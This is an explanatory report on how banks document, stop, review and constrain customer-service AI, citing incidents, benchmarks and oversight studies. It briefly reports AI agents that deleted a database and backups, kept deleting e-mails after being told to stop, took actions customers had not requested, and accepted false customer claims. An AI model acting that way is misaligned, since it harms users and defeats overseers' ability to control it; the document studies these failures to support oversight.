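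At Knight, staff had to spend a good deal of time filling gaps and correcting errors in the basic description of the firm's systems and controls before they could evaluate any controls. The compliance department began the description in 2011 and was still adding important systems and controls the following spring. The description left out one trading desk until July 2012, although that desk had made erroneous trades over the previous months.

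National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* points out that a bank's existing plan for security incidents may not cover faults in the AI. For example, a plan that begins with "the security team detects an intrusion" does not help a team leader who finds that the AI has quoted last year's transfer fee.

A small bank whose chatbot only answers questions could fit the first three documents on one page. If it has time to write only one of them properly, it should write the stop procedure, because staff can reconstruct an inventory later but can't calmly work out how to stop the system while it is misleading customers.

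### Steps that people can follow under pressure

Some of the most useful official guidance comes from industries where a badly handled shutdown can kill people. US workplace-safety rules require plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to have a written emergency shutdown procedure that states when to shut down and assigns the job to qualified operators. The employer must also certify every year that the plant's operating procedures are current and accurate. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidance for Preparing Standard Operating Procedures* (2007) recommends concise, step-by-step instructions. It also suggests that someone other than the writer try out the draft, which helps because the writer usually knows the system too well to notice a missing step.

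A bank's procedure might contain this sentence: "Where incorrect information is identified, the relevant functionality should be disabled and stakeholders notified as appropriate." It names nobody, sets no time limit and combines two actions. If the system is quoting the wrong fee, the team leader has to decide who the stakeholders are while customers continue to see it.

Each step should contain one action, so that someone who is interrupted can find her place again. Any condition should come before the action. A hurried reader who sees "Switch off the topic, unless it takes fraud reports and no staff are on duty" may switch it off before reaching "unless". Steps should name roles rather than individuals, because people change jobs more often than a bank reissues procedures. With a time limit, the reader knows when to stop trying and ring the next person.

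Writers most often leave out the check, even though the last two parts of a stop can fail without anyone noticing. The software may still be using its own copy of the old setting, or the filter for a topic may miss an unusual question. The step should therefore end with something the reader can see, such as the fixed page appearing in place of an AI answer.

Research on checklists suggests that a well-written checklist is not enough by itself. Haynes and colleagues, in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), found that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals introduced a 19-item checklist. Urbach and colleagues, in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), found that deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% when 101 hospitals adopted such checklists, a difference that could easily be chance.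 Both studies compared periods before and after adoption, so other changes could have affected the results, and Ontario's lower death rate left less room for improvement. Still, a plausible explanation for the different results is that the eight hospitals put more effort into changing how their staff worked, while some in Ontario mostly added a form.

Written procedures also drift from what people do. The water-utility crews, for example, had formal checklists that almost never led to a stop. So a bank should watch a few real stops before it writes the procedure. If team leaders already call a particular engineer who always picks up, the procedure should either include that call or provide a faster alternative.

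Team leaders on weekend shifts are a better source than managers on whether a bank can stop its AI, because they would know whether the kill switch login works. In the survey of US banks' readiness to stop AI, 30% of respondents were directors or senior directors and another 31% were vice-presidents or top executives, according to Wolters Kluwer. Few of them are likely to operate a kill switch themselves, so their answers show how prepared they think their banks are.

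A language model can help draft the procedures. The OCC prepared its framework for examiners with AI assistance, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text. Approving a stop procedure should also include carrying out every step on the real screens, because a model can easily describe a button that doesn't exist.

### A stop procedure and its log entry

This is the example bank's page for stopping one topic while staff are at work. It is version 4, in force from 2 November 2026, and the head of customer service owns it.

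| Step | If or when | Who | Action | Time limit | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You suspect a wrong answer | Any employee | Report the topic on the fault screen | 1 minute | A report number appears |
| 2 | A report arrives | Team leader | Compare the AI's answer with the bank's published terms | 3 minutes | You can point to the line that settles it |
| 3 | The answer is right | Team leader | Clear the report | Before the 3 minutes end | The topic shows "on" |
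| 4 | The answer is wrong, or you can't tell | Team leader | Switch the topic off | At once; the software does it after 3 minutes | The topic shows "off" |
| 5 | The topic has been off for a minute | Team leader | Ask the AI the topic's test question | 1 minute | The fixed page appears |
| 6 | The AI still answers | Team leader | Ring the engineer on call | At once | The engineer repeats the report number |
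| 7 | The topic is off | Team leader | Move open conversations on the topic to staff | 2 minutes | The list of open conversations is empty |
| 8 | The duty officer hasn't acknowledged the automatic message | Team leader | Ring the duty officer | 2 minutes after the stop | The officer's name appears on the screen |
| 9 | Nobody has begun a repair | Engineer on call | Save a copy of the AI's documents and settings | 15 minutes | The copy opens |

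Under step 4, doubt is a reason to stop, which suits a topic that staff can easily take over. The test question in step 5 should be one that the filter might miss, such as "What does it cost to send money to my sister in Poland?"

The wrong answers stop at most five minutes after someone first suspects a problem: one minute to report it, three to compare and one for the software to pick up the new setting. In that time, the AI quotes the old fee to about three customers whose conversations it finishes itself, and may quote it to two more before passing them to staff.

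The page does not cover nights, when only the duty officer may stop a topic and nobody is there to take over conversations. A second page for the duty officer is better than adding a night exception to every row. Both pages need copies that staff can read when the bank's network is down, which may mean paper.

Following the procedure on Tuesday 10 November would produce an entry like this in the stop log.

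| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stop | Number 31 of 2026: topic, transfers abroad |
| Procedure followed | Version 4 |
| First seen | 10:42, by an employee, after a handoff |
| Reported | 10:43 |
| Confirmed and switched off | 10:45, by the team leader |
| Test question | 10:47, fixed page appeared |
| Open conversations | 5 moved to staff by 10:48 |
| Duty officer | Acknowledged at 10:46; judged it a serious error at 10:55 |
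| Evidence | Copy saved at 10:58 |
| Versions in force | Model, instructions, document store and fee table, each with its number |
| What happened | The AI quoted last year's fee. The old table was still in the document store. |
| Restart | 15:20, by the duty officer; see restart record 31 |

The software can and should fill in almost all the times automatically, because people who have just been through an incident are bad at remembering exact times. Staff then enter only the time someone first saw the fault, how serious it is, and two sentences about what happened. A report that the team leader clears at step 3 also needs an entry, because three cleared reports on one topic in a week may mean that the AI is wrong in a way the published terms don't settle.

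### Owners, approvers and auditors

A procedure's owner should be someone whose staff will suffer if it is wrong. The approver should be whoever holds the authority it delegates, and the auditor should not have written any of it. The example bank has added a product manager, who runs the AI day to day.

| Document | Owner | Approver | Fixed review | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
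| Inventory entry | Product manager | Operations director | Every three months | The software grants the listed permissions and no others |
| Permitted-use statement | Product manager | Risk department | Yearly | Sampled conversations stay inside it |
| Authority table | Operations director | Accountable executive | Every three months | Everyone who may stop the AI can log in |
| Monitoring procedure | Head of customer service | Risk department | Every six months | Reviewers read the planned number of conversations |
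| Stop procedure | Head of customer service | Operations director | Every six months | Staff have the current version to hand |
| Fallback plan | Head of customer service | Operations director | Yearly | Reserve staff exist and their logins work |
| Stop log | Duty officer | None | Monthly | Entries match the software's own records |
| Restart record | Whoever restarts the AI | None | After each restart | The tester did not make the repair |
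| Training record | Team leaders | Head of customer service | Monthly | Nobody on shift has practised only an old version |

Layers of approval did little to help Knight. Its compliance department wrote procedures for reviewing the firm's controls, a control group carried them out, a senior person from the business approved the work, and a compliance analyst was supposed to review it all again twice a year. But staff disagreed about whether some of these procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed. No reviewer considered whether the order router could malfunction. Asking two people to explain each procedure separately before it was approved would have quickly exposed that kind of disagreement.

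Auditors need to be able to reconstruct a stop from the records without interviewing anyone. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* reports that MAS's draft guidelines asked institutions to document AI development well enough for an independent reviewer to understand it and potentially replicate the results. By the same standard, an auditor who receives entry 31 should be able to find the wrong answer, the table it came from and the five conversations that staff took over. Greenberg Traurig notes the OCC's view that consequential, fast-changing or highly autonomous uses of AI may warrant more frequent auditing.

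Version control lets the bank establish exactly which version of the procedures was in force at 10:42 on 10 November. Every page carries a version number and a date, one fixed address always holds the current copy, and the owner archives old versions instead of deleting them. Paper copies are the weak point, so each should carry a date after which staff must replace it. The model, its instructions and its documents need version numbers too, because the bank can't work out why the AI quoted the old fee from records of the procedure alone.

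The law sets no single retention period for these records. US brokers, for example, must keep old versions of their supervisory manuals for three years after they stop using them. US banks must keep evidence of compliance with the rules on electronic transfers for two years, and a customer in England normally has six years to sue for breach of contract. But transcripts contain personal data, which data protection law forbids a bank to keep longer than it needs. The example bank could keep ordinary transcripts for two years, and old procedures, stop logs and restart records for seven, since these contain little about customers. It would keep transcripts connected with a stop until it had settled every claim.

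### Reviews after events and by the calendar

If a bank reviews its procedures only once a year and changes can come at any time, a page that becomes outdated will stay wrong for six months on average. Reviewing every three months cuts this to about six weeks, which is still a long time for a stop procedure to send people to a button the supplier has moved. Steptoe reports that the OCC makes a similar point about testing, that a check on one date may not be enough for a system that changes with each model update, new instruction or supplier's modification. Certain events should therefore trigger a review regardless of the schedule.

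| Event | What to review | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Permitted-use statement, monitoring procedure, test questions | Before customers use it |
| Changed fee | Document store, help pages, expected answers in the morning test | Before the fee takes effect |
| Supplier's update | Inventory entry, stop controls, handoff | Before it goes live, or the same day if it came without notice |
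| Complaints on a topic at twice the usual level | Permitted-use statement, triggers | Within a week |
| A stop | Stop procedure, authority table, fallback plan | Within a week |

The wrong transfer fee began with a missed review of this kind, when the fee changed and nobody replaced the table in the document store. The expected answer in the morning test has to change on the same day as the fee, or the test will pass when the system quotes the old one.

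A review after a stop can easily be too narrow. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using data from a weekend disaster exercise when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added a line to its disaster-recovery checklist. According to the SEC, it did not consider which of its other systems could send mistaken orders, and ten months later one of them did. Whoever reviews stop 31 should therefore check which other topics depend on an old document. They should also remove any step the team leader didn't need, because adding a line after every incident will soon make the procedure too long.

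Scheduled reviews are still useful because some changes happen without an event that would prompt a review. Staff find shortcuts, deputies move to other departments, and a supplier may alter its model without telling anyone.

#### DPD's chatbot after an update

In January 2024, the British arm of the parcel company DPD switched off the AI in its customer-service chat after it swore at a customer and wrote a poem about its own uselessness. The company said, "An error occurred after a system update yesterday", and added that it had immediately disabled the AI (Fortune, 2024). DPD had used AI in the chat alongside human staff for several years, according to International Business Times UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears*. Gregory (2024), in *Delivery firm’s AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company*, reported that the company had disabled only part of the chatbot service.

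DPD's response seems to have been sound, because it stopped only part of the system and customers could still reach people. The weakness came earlier, since a customer found the fault and published it. The customer had encouraged the chatbot to misbehave, as members of the public predictably will, so a few similar test questions after the update might have caught the problem first.

The fault was also easy to notice, because a swearing chatbot is funny enough for people to share, and it did little harm beyond embarrassment. If an update had made the chatbot give the wrong deadline for claiming compensation, the error might have continued for weeks. A review after an update should therefore spend more time on fees, deadlines and handoffs than on bad language.

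#### What the MindForge handbook advises

The most detailed advice on suppliers' updates comes from Singapore. MAS leads Project MindForge, in which banks such as DBS and HSBC worked with insurers and technology companies such as Google Cloud and Nvidia. The project released its AI Risk Management Toolkit on 20 March 2026, according to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. The toolkit's main part is an operational handbook with case studies from the participants. Linklaters describes a companion handbook for executives, which supports institutions at different stages of adopting AI.

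The operational handbook has four parts: oversight, risk management, the life cycle of each system, and "enablers" such as skills and infrastructure. These contain 17 recommendations, each with a set of practices. Hogan Lovells explains that none is binding, but thinks the handbook and the MAS guidelines together make MAS more likely to look at AI governance in routine inspections.

The handbook warns that a supplier may add AI to a product that had none, or change AI that the bank already uses. It recommends that banks first find out which of their suppliers' products contain AI, and ask suppliers directly when contracts come up for renewal, according to Fintech News Singapore. Suppliers can then fill in a template called the AI Card, which covers the model, its intended use, its limitations, how the bank can monitor it and its training data. The handbook encourages institutions to adapt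 the template. For banks that need to be able to stop a system, the most valuable addition would be a line on who can switch the product off, at what hours and how quickly.

Suppliers often decline to disclose their training data. The handbook suggests three substitutes: a promise to cover certain legal costs, an outside auditor's confirmation, or the bank's own tests of how the product behaves. Tests are the most useful for a customer-service system, because only they could reveal a wrong fee before customers see it. But the results apply only to the version tested, so the bank has to repeat the tests after each update. The handbook also advises monitoring products continuously, reassessing them periodically, and reviewing any product that staff have begun to use for a new purpose.

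Fintech News Singapore itself suggests a one-page policy on what to accept when a supplier's answers are incomplete. It expects most suppliers to agree, if asked, to notify a bank of material changes. That may be optimistic for a small bank, but the bank loses nothing by asking.

The Association of Banks in Singapore published a handbook on generative AI four days after the toolkit. It draws on more than 30 uses of AI at member banks and comes with a spreadsheet that shows where in a system's life each safeguard belongs. Its two worked examples cover summarising documents and writing code, so a bank would have to adapt them considerably for a system that talks to customers.

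### Does the paperwork displace attention?

American bank regulators have complained about too much documentation. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve told its examiners not to be distracted by "excessive attention" to processes, procedures and documentation that pose no material risk to a bank's soundness, according to Simpson Thacher's *Fed Issues New Principles To Significantly Shift Bank Supervisory Priorities* (2025). Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, wants to move away from "check-the-box" exercises. He cited Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023 after supervisors identified the hazards but did not make the bank act, as Starling Insights (unrelated to Starling Bank) reported.

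Knight is evidence for this view as well as against it. The rule required its chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls complied, but in March 2012 the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Eight senior employees had signed statements with a similar mistake. The chief executive didn't notice the error, and correct wording would not have stopped any orders.

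The regulators' complaint is about what examiners should spend time on, but a bank has its own reasons for writing procedures down. A wrong transfer fee will never threaten a bank's soundness, yet the team leader still needs to know which button to press. Knight's certificate described other documents, whereas the missing double-check procedure would have told a technician what to do. A bank can cut many documents like the certificate before it cuts any instructions that staff need to act.

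The second kind takes a modest amount of time if the documents stay short. Suppose the example bank has five use cases, each with its own inventory entry, permitted-use statement, monitoring procedure, stop procedure and fallback plan. Including the authority table, stop log and training record, there are 78 fixed reviews a year, which take 39 hours at half an hour each. If twenty events a year each require a review of three documents, that adds 30 hours. The total is 69 hours, about as much time as the bank spends reading conversations in one week.

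The time could easily triple if every review needed a meeting and five signatures, and reviewers would then start approving pages without reading them. One owner and one approver are enough for most of these documents. Even a short, current plan can be wrong about what people are able to do. An opinion article in American Banker says banks' continuity plans "look robust" on paper, with their manual reviews, fallback queues and rerouting rules, but questions whether they would work in practice.

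## Writing the instructions that the AI follows

A bank employee who takes a report of a disputed card payment follows a written procedure, and an AI that talks to the customer before the employee does needs its own version. That version comes from three sources: the system prompt, which the bank's software places before every conversation; retrieved documents, which the software adds when a request calls for them; and tool definitions, which describe what each tool does and what information the AI must supply to use it.

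A model doesn't always follow its instructions, so the bank has to write the rules clearly and decide which ones are too important to leave to the model.

### Turning a staff procedure into instructions

*τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a test of how AI agents cope with customers' emotions, includes a system prompt for an invented bank. The prompt lists what the agent may do, such as freezing cards. The agent must identify the customer first, help only one customer per conversation, and not make up procedures. It identifies customers by looking up their e-mail address. This is fine for a test, but at a real bank anyone who knew a customer's address could pass as that customer.

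Rules can also go into the tool definitions. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes software that adds guidance to a tool's description, so the rule is in the model's context when it chooses the tool.

Suppose the example bank's staff procedure for disputed card payments has five steps: check the customer's identity, find the payment, ask whether the customer recognises it, block the card if necessary, and open a dispute. An experienced employee adds a lot to these steps. She knows that a shop may appear on a statement under its parent company's name and that a relative may have used the card. She reads "if necessary" as "if somebody else could have the card or its number". If the customer seems to be repeating someone else's words, she suspects that a fraudster is coaching them on another line. When a case puzzles her, she asks a colleague.

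The AI can follow these procedures only if someone writes them down. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a real clinic's patient registration procedure. It has staff verify insurance at two separate steps without explaining how, or why they should do it twice. Clinic staff can probably fill in the missing details, but a model has to guess.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on serving simulated customers of an invented bank and sorted their failures. About 23% of the failures involved inefficient searching or unwarranted assumptions. When a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards and didn't ask. About another 5% came from doing things in the wrong order. One customer wanted to dispute a payment and raise a credit limit, but the bank automatically rejected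 limit increases while a dispute was pending. Many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them.

In about 4% of failures, the agent accepted the customer's claims too readily. When a customer claimed that all disputes had been approved, many agents paid the credits without checking, although the bank's system showed that a dispute was still under review.

The example bank can turn some of its employee's knowledge into conditions and actions:

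- If the customer doesn't recognise the shop, show its other trading names before opening a dispute.
- If the customer's account conflicts with the bank's records, take no action on it and hand over.
- If two readings of the request would lead to different actions, ask which one the customer means.
- If no instruction fits, hand over.

The last line only crudely replaces the employee's sense of when to ask, since the AI must first notice that none of the other lines fits the case. Adding a line for every exception also makes the instructions longer, and models follow long instructions less reliably.

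### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The best-known test of whether AI agents follow service rules is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service AI. It gives agents a written policy and tools for changing a database of shop orders or flight bookings, and a language model plays the customer. Each task has only one correct final database state, so software can mark the result. GPT-4o, then among the best models, completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks.

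Those scores are now out of date, and the airline figure was never exact, because 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys, according to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a results page at Princeton University. The benchmark's more lasting contribution is a measure called pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over all tasks. If *c* of *n* attempts succeed, the estimate for a task is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. An agent that succeeds on six of eight attempts has a success rate of 75%, but its pass^4 is only 15/70, or 21%. GPT-4o's success rate on the shop tasks was 61%, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

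A bank needs this figure because an average success rate of 90% can describe two different systems. One handles nine out of ten types of request perfectly and always fails on the tenth. Testers will find the tenth type quickly, and the bank can send those requests to staff. The other system fails one time in ten on every type, so its pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or 66%. Any single test of this system will probably go well, but two customers with identical disputes may get different treatment.

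The example bank's morning test asks each question once. If a fault affects one in ten answers to a question, the test would miss it on nine mornings out of ten. If the bank asked the question eight times each morning, it would see at least one failure on 57% of mornings. Repeating all fifty questions eight times may be excessive, but the bank could repeat those about fraud reports and disputed payments.

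### Scores on banking tasks

Shi and colleagues built the banking version of the test, τ-Banking, which Sierra released in March 2026. The agent has to search 698 documents for the bank's rules and for some of its own tools. An average task requires about 19 documents and nearly ten tool calls. The best agent completed 25.5% of the 97 tasks on the first attempt, and none completed more than 13.4% on all four attempts. When the researchers gave agents exactly the documents they needed, the best score rose to only 39.7%, so finding the right procedure was only part of the difficulty.

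The best score has roughly doubled since March. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* later reported that GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of tasks on the first attempt and 20.6% on all four attempts. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a results page from a company that tests AI models, now lists Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The two companies may have given the models different search tools, so their figures aren't strictly comparable.

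The leading model still fails about half the tasks, but it would fail less often in practice because the tasks are deliberately difficult and most customers ask simpler questions. GPT-5.5 completed 20.6% of the tasks four times running. If it had the same 37.4% chance on every task, it would have done so for only 2% of them, so there must be some tasks that it handles fairly dependably. A bank that ran its own test this way could identify those types of request and limit the AI to them.

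Sierra also found that weaker agents often took the right action and then another the customer hadn't asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute as well as ordering a replacement card. The instructions for a disputed payment should therefore define where the AI's work starts and ends.

Phone calls are harder for AI agents than chats. In Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, voice agents completed 26% to 38% of tasks on noisy calls with interruptions, while text agents completed about 54%, or 85% if they could reason at length before replying. Identity checks were the main obstacle on calls, because an agent that misheard one letter of a name or e-mail address couldn't continue. The tasks didn't involve banking, but a bank could avoid this problem by having callers confirm their identity in the app or type a code on the keypad.

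Tests of written procedures outside customer service show similar progress. SOP-Bench, by Nandi and colleagues at Amazon, contains more than 1,800 tasks from ten industries, including checks on business customers in finance. In 2025, its two agent designs completed an average of 27% and 48% of tasks. *STAGE*, by Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), reports that four inexpensive models completed 85% to 94% of the tasks in one of the benchmark's procedures.

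### Right result, missing steps

τ-bench and τ-Banking check the final state of the database, so an agent can pass while leaving out something that it should have told the customer. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CXBench*, marked the result and the procedure separately. One of their examples is a disputed payment under the US rules on electronic transfers. If a customer reports an error by speaking to the bank and the bank wants written confirmation, it must say so at the time and give an address. Two agents can file identical disputes while only one of them gives the notice.

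In the 20 banking tasks, the seven models reached the right result in 94% of runs, but they also followed the procedure in only 6%, or eight runs out of 140. The marking was strict, since one missed requirement failed a run, and the strongest models of late 2026 weren't tested. The AI grader also made mistakes, failing about 15% of the runs that an expert had passed in a comparison, but errors of that size can't explain the gap between 94% and 6%.

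Agents seem to leave out required steps more often than they take forbidden ones. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested agents on software for managing customer records. In trials that prohibited certain actions, the agents avoided all of them 91% of the time, and most failures came from missing work. A bank that tests only for forbidden actions could therefore pass an AI that regularly skips a legal notice.

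The most relevant evidence for a bank comes from BMO, a Canadian bank, where Luo and colleagues tested an AI on the bank's procedure for disputed card payments. They ran the same three inexpensive models on 50 synthetic cases under two arrangements. In the first, one agent received the whole policy and decided what to do next. In the second, called STAGE, ordinary code controlled the order of 26 steps, and the model saw only the part of the policy that applied to the current step.

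| BMO's card-dispute procedure | One agent with the whole policy | Code controls the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Right result on all three attempts | 24% to 54% of cases | 70% to 96% of cases |
| Every required step done, longest procedures | 0% of runs | 70% to 91% of runs |
| Cost of the model per case | 1 to 7 US cents | 3 to 21 US cents |

On the longest procedures, the single agent reached the right result without taking a forbidden action in 72% to 77% of runs, but it never completed every required step. Length was part of the problem. When the researchers kept the code in control but showed two of the models the whole policy at every step, the rate of success on all three attempts fell by 32 percentage points for one model and 74 for the other.

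Suppose one contact in a hundred at the example bank is a disputed payment, or 120 a day. With the best of the three models, the single agent got 71% of cases right on an average attempt, which would leave about 35 mishandled disputes a day. With code in control, the same model got 96% right, which would leave about five. Stronger models would probably narrow the gap, but using code would still be worth the small effort as a precaution. The main danger, which Luo and colleagues acknowledge, is that if somebody builds the steps wrongly, the AI will follow the wrong procedure every time.

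### Which rules to enforce in software

A software check always gives the same decision for the same request under the same rules, whereas a model may not. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) makes this consistency a design principle. In *LeanGuard* (2026), agents working without a check made at least 33 forbidden changes to customers' data. When software checked each tool call first, it blocked every call that broke its rules. The share of tasks completed hardly changed, at 70.9% with the check and 72.7% without it. It fell to 68.9% when the software refused calls without giving a reason, so a refusal should tell the AI what is missing.

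Software should enforce a rule if breaking it once could do serious harm and the bank's data show whether the AI has followed it. Identity checks qualify, and *FraudBench* (2026) calls them the most important safeguard in its simulated bank, because several kinds of fraud depend on getting past them. Payment limits also qualify, since the software only has to compare two numbers.

Banks have to rely on instructions to control the AI's tone, explanations and follow-up questions, because software can't easily judge these. The difficult rules are the important ones about language, such as "never promise a refund". *NOMOS* (2026), another system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, doesn't cover rules about what an AI may say. In CXBench, 466 runs reached the right result through a faulty procedure. Of these, 329 passed the software rules on order and permissions and failed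 only on requirements that the AI grader judged from the conversation.

The bank can enforce some of these rules with software instead of relying on the model to follow them. If the law requires a notice, software can insert the approved text whenever a customer opens a dispute. It can also handle a mandatory handoff by transferring the customer to staff when the dispute is filed.

At the example bank, where an employee takes over every dispute, the work could be divided like this.

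| Step | Left to instructions | Enforced in software |
|---|---|---|
| Check identity | Explain why the customer has to log in | Card and dispute tools refuse every call before login |
| Find the payment | Ask which payment it is; show the shop's other names | The AI can read only this customer's payments |
| Protect the card | Ask who has the card; explain what a freeze does | The customer confirms the freeze; the AI has no tool for cancelling |
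| Open the dispute | Draft a description in the customer's own words | The customer confirms the payment, amount and reason; software files the dispute and issues a case number |
| Give legal notices | Answer questions about them | Software inserts the approved text |
| Decide on a refund | Make no promises | The AI has no refund tool; an employee decides |
| Hand over | Recognise a dispute in unusual wording | Filing the dispute transfers the customer to staff |

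The last row has a gap. If a customer writes "What's this shop in Leeds?" and the AI treats it as a general question, the AI never calls the dispute tool and no software rule applies. A button marked "I don't recognise this" beside every payment in the app would let customers open a dispute without relying on the AI to interpret their message correctly.

Instructions also need checking before release. The digital bank Nubank automatically examines "skills", packages that give its AI agents new abilities, before staff can share them widely. Evident's *New model?* reports that the bank has examined more than 2,000 skills and found 1,600 potential risks, about 1,000 of which it has fixed. The example bank could test each changed instruction on past disputes several times, since one good result is weak evidence that the instruction works reliably.

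### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer a wrong answer about fares, an error that checks on tool calls would not have prevented. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's own bereavement page, where the stated policy did not allow the reduction after travel.

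Moffatt bought tickets, applied within a week, and spent months trying to get a partial refund. In February 2023, an employee pointed to the link and admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal said customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was right and another wrong,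 and did not have to check one against the other.

The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that someone carelessly made a misleading statement and another person lost money by reasonably relying on it. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

As Business Law Today notes, this case was decided by a tribunal, not a court. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never produced, so a better-prepared company might have a stronger defence. But the tribunal's reasoning is fairly ordinary, and a bank would be unwise to expect a link to the correct fee table to excuse a wrong answer. The airline did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so nobody can tell from the case whether a language model invented the rule or staff had loaded an incorrect one.

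### One approved source, and one mistake everywhere

The most direct way to prevent such contradictions is to keep each fact and rule in one approved record, which software publishes to the public website, the staff's screens and the AI's document store. The example bank would then have had no separate copy of last year's fee table to overlook.

The AI may still repeat information from the shared record incorrectly. For fees and deadlines, software can insert the figure into the reply so that the model doesn't have to write it. Access to some lines of the record should also be restricted. If the record includes the amount above which staff look more closely for fraud, that line should be left out of the AI's documents, because a persistent customer may get the AI to reveal it.

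The drawback is that one typing error in the shared record now reaches every person and system that uses it. Suppose an employee enters 15 instead of 5 as the fee for a transfer abroad. The AI quotes 15, the website shows 15, and the staff who take over 24 conversations an hour on the topic confirm it. When the team leader compares the AI's answer with the published terms, they match, so she clears the report. If she stopped the AI from answering on the topic anyway, customers would see a fixed page with the same wrong fee. The morning test would also pass if its expected answers came from the shared record.

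A second person should therefore approve each change to the record, and at least one check has to use a source outside the record. For fees, the best candidate is the payment system, which holds the amount the bank actually charges. Every morning, software can compare the published fee with the fees charged on the previous day's transfers. When an employee reports a wrong answer, the team leader's screen can show both figures. If the two figures differ, she should stop the topic and take down the fixed page without waiting to learn which is right.

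## Testing whether people notice faults and stop the system

If somebody types the wrong fee into the example bank's shared record, two different figures appear on the team leader's screen. The software can't make her notice the difference or make her switch off the topic. A stop can fail because nobody notices the fault, someone notices it but does nothing, or someone acts too late.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates monitoring from intervention. Monitoring depends on whether people detect the signs of a fault and interpret them correctly, while intervention depends on whether they have the opportunity, ability and resources to act. A bank therefore has to know which one failed, because training reviewers to spot more errors won't help if staff already see them but don't report them.

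Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly reported failures of AI systems in a similar way. One coding agent wrote a faulty access check that went out in more than 170 apps before anyone noticed. Another deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to stop it. A third kept deleting a user's e-mails after the user repeatedly told it to stop. The collection depends on what journalists and others chose to report, so it can't show how common each kind of failure is.

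### Why people miss faults

In the most detailed recent experiment, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short programming tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

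Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 attempts. In 34 of the 43 failures, nothing they did could have exposed it, usually because they reran an example or asked the agent to check its own work. In five more, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen. In the last four, the participant recognised the fault but didn't manage to fix it. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures, so a bank would learn very little by asking reviewers how sure they are.

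After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results. The share of hidden faults that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the improvement is still a good reason to show reviewers what they missed.

Participants' alertness faded quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after an obvious one, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

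Older research on monitoring supports this. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), people detect fewer signals as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. This makes the job of the example bank's reviewer particularly difficult. On a normal day, 200 conversations contain an average of 0.4 serious errors, so the reviewer may read for two or three full days between errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends shifts and rotation between tasks. Five people reading for two hours each would cost the bank no more than one person reading for ten hours.

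#### Advice that people follow when it is wrong

People also miss faults because the AI has already given them an answer. In an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

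People also often accept wrong suggestions from language models. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which the model was unsure. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers didn't show the same pattern.

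AI assistance has also made reviewers more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that points reviewers to the relevant passages in debt cases where the defendant never responded. Accuracy rose by 6.0%, and the time spent on each legal requirement fell by more than 25%. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts relied too much on the AI when they could see its verdict. Another form of assistance raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not measurably lower it when the AI was wrong.

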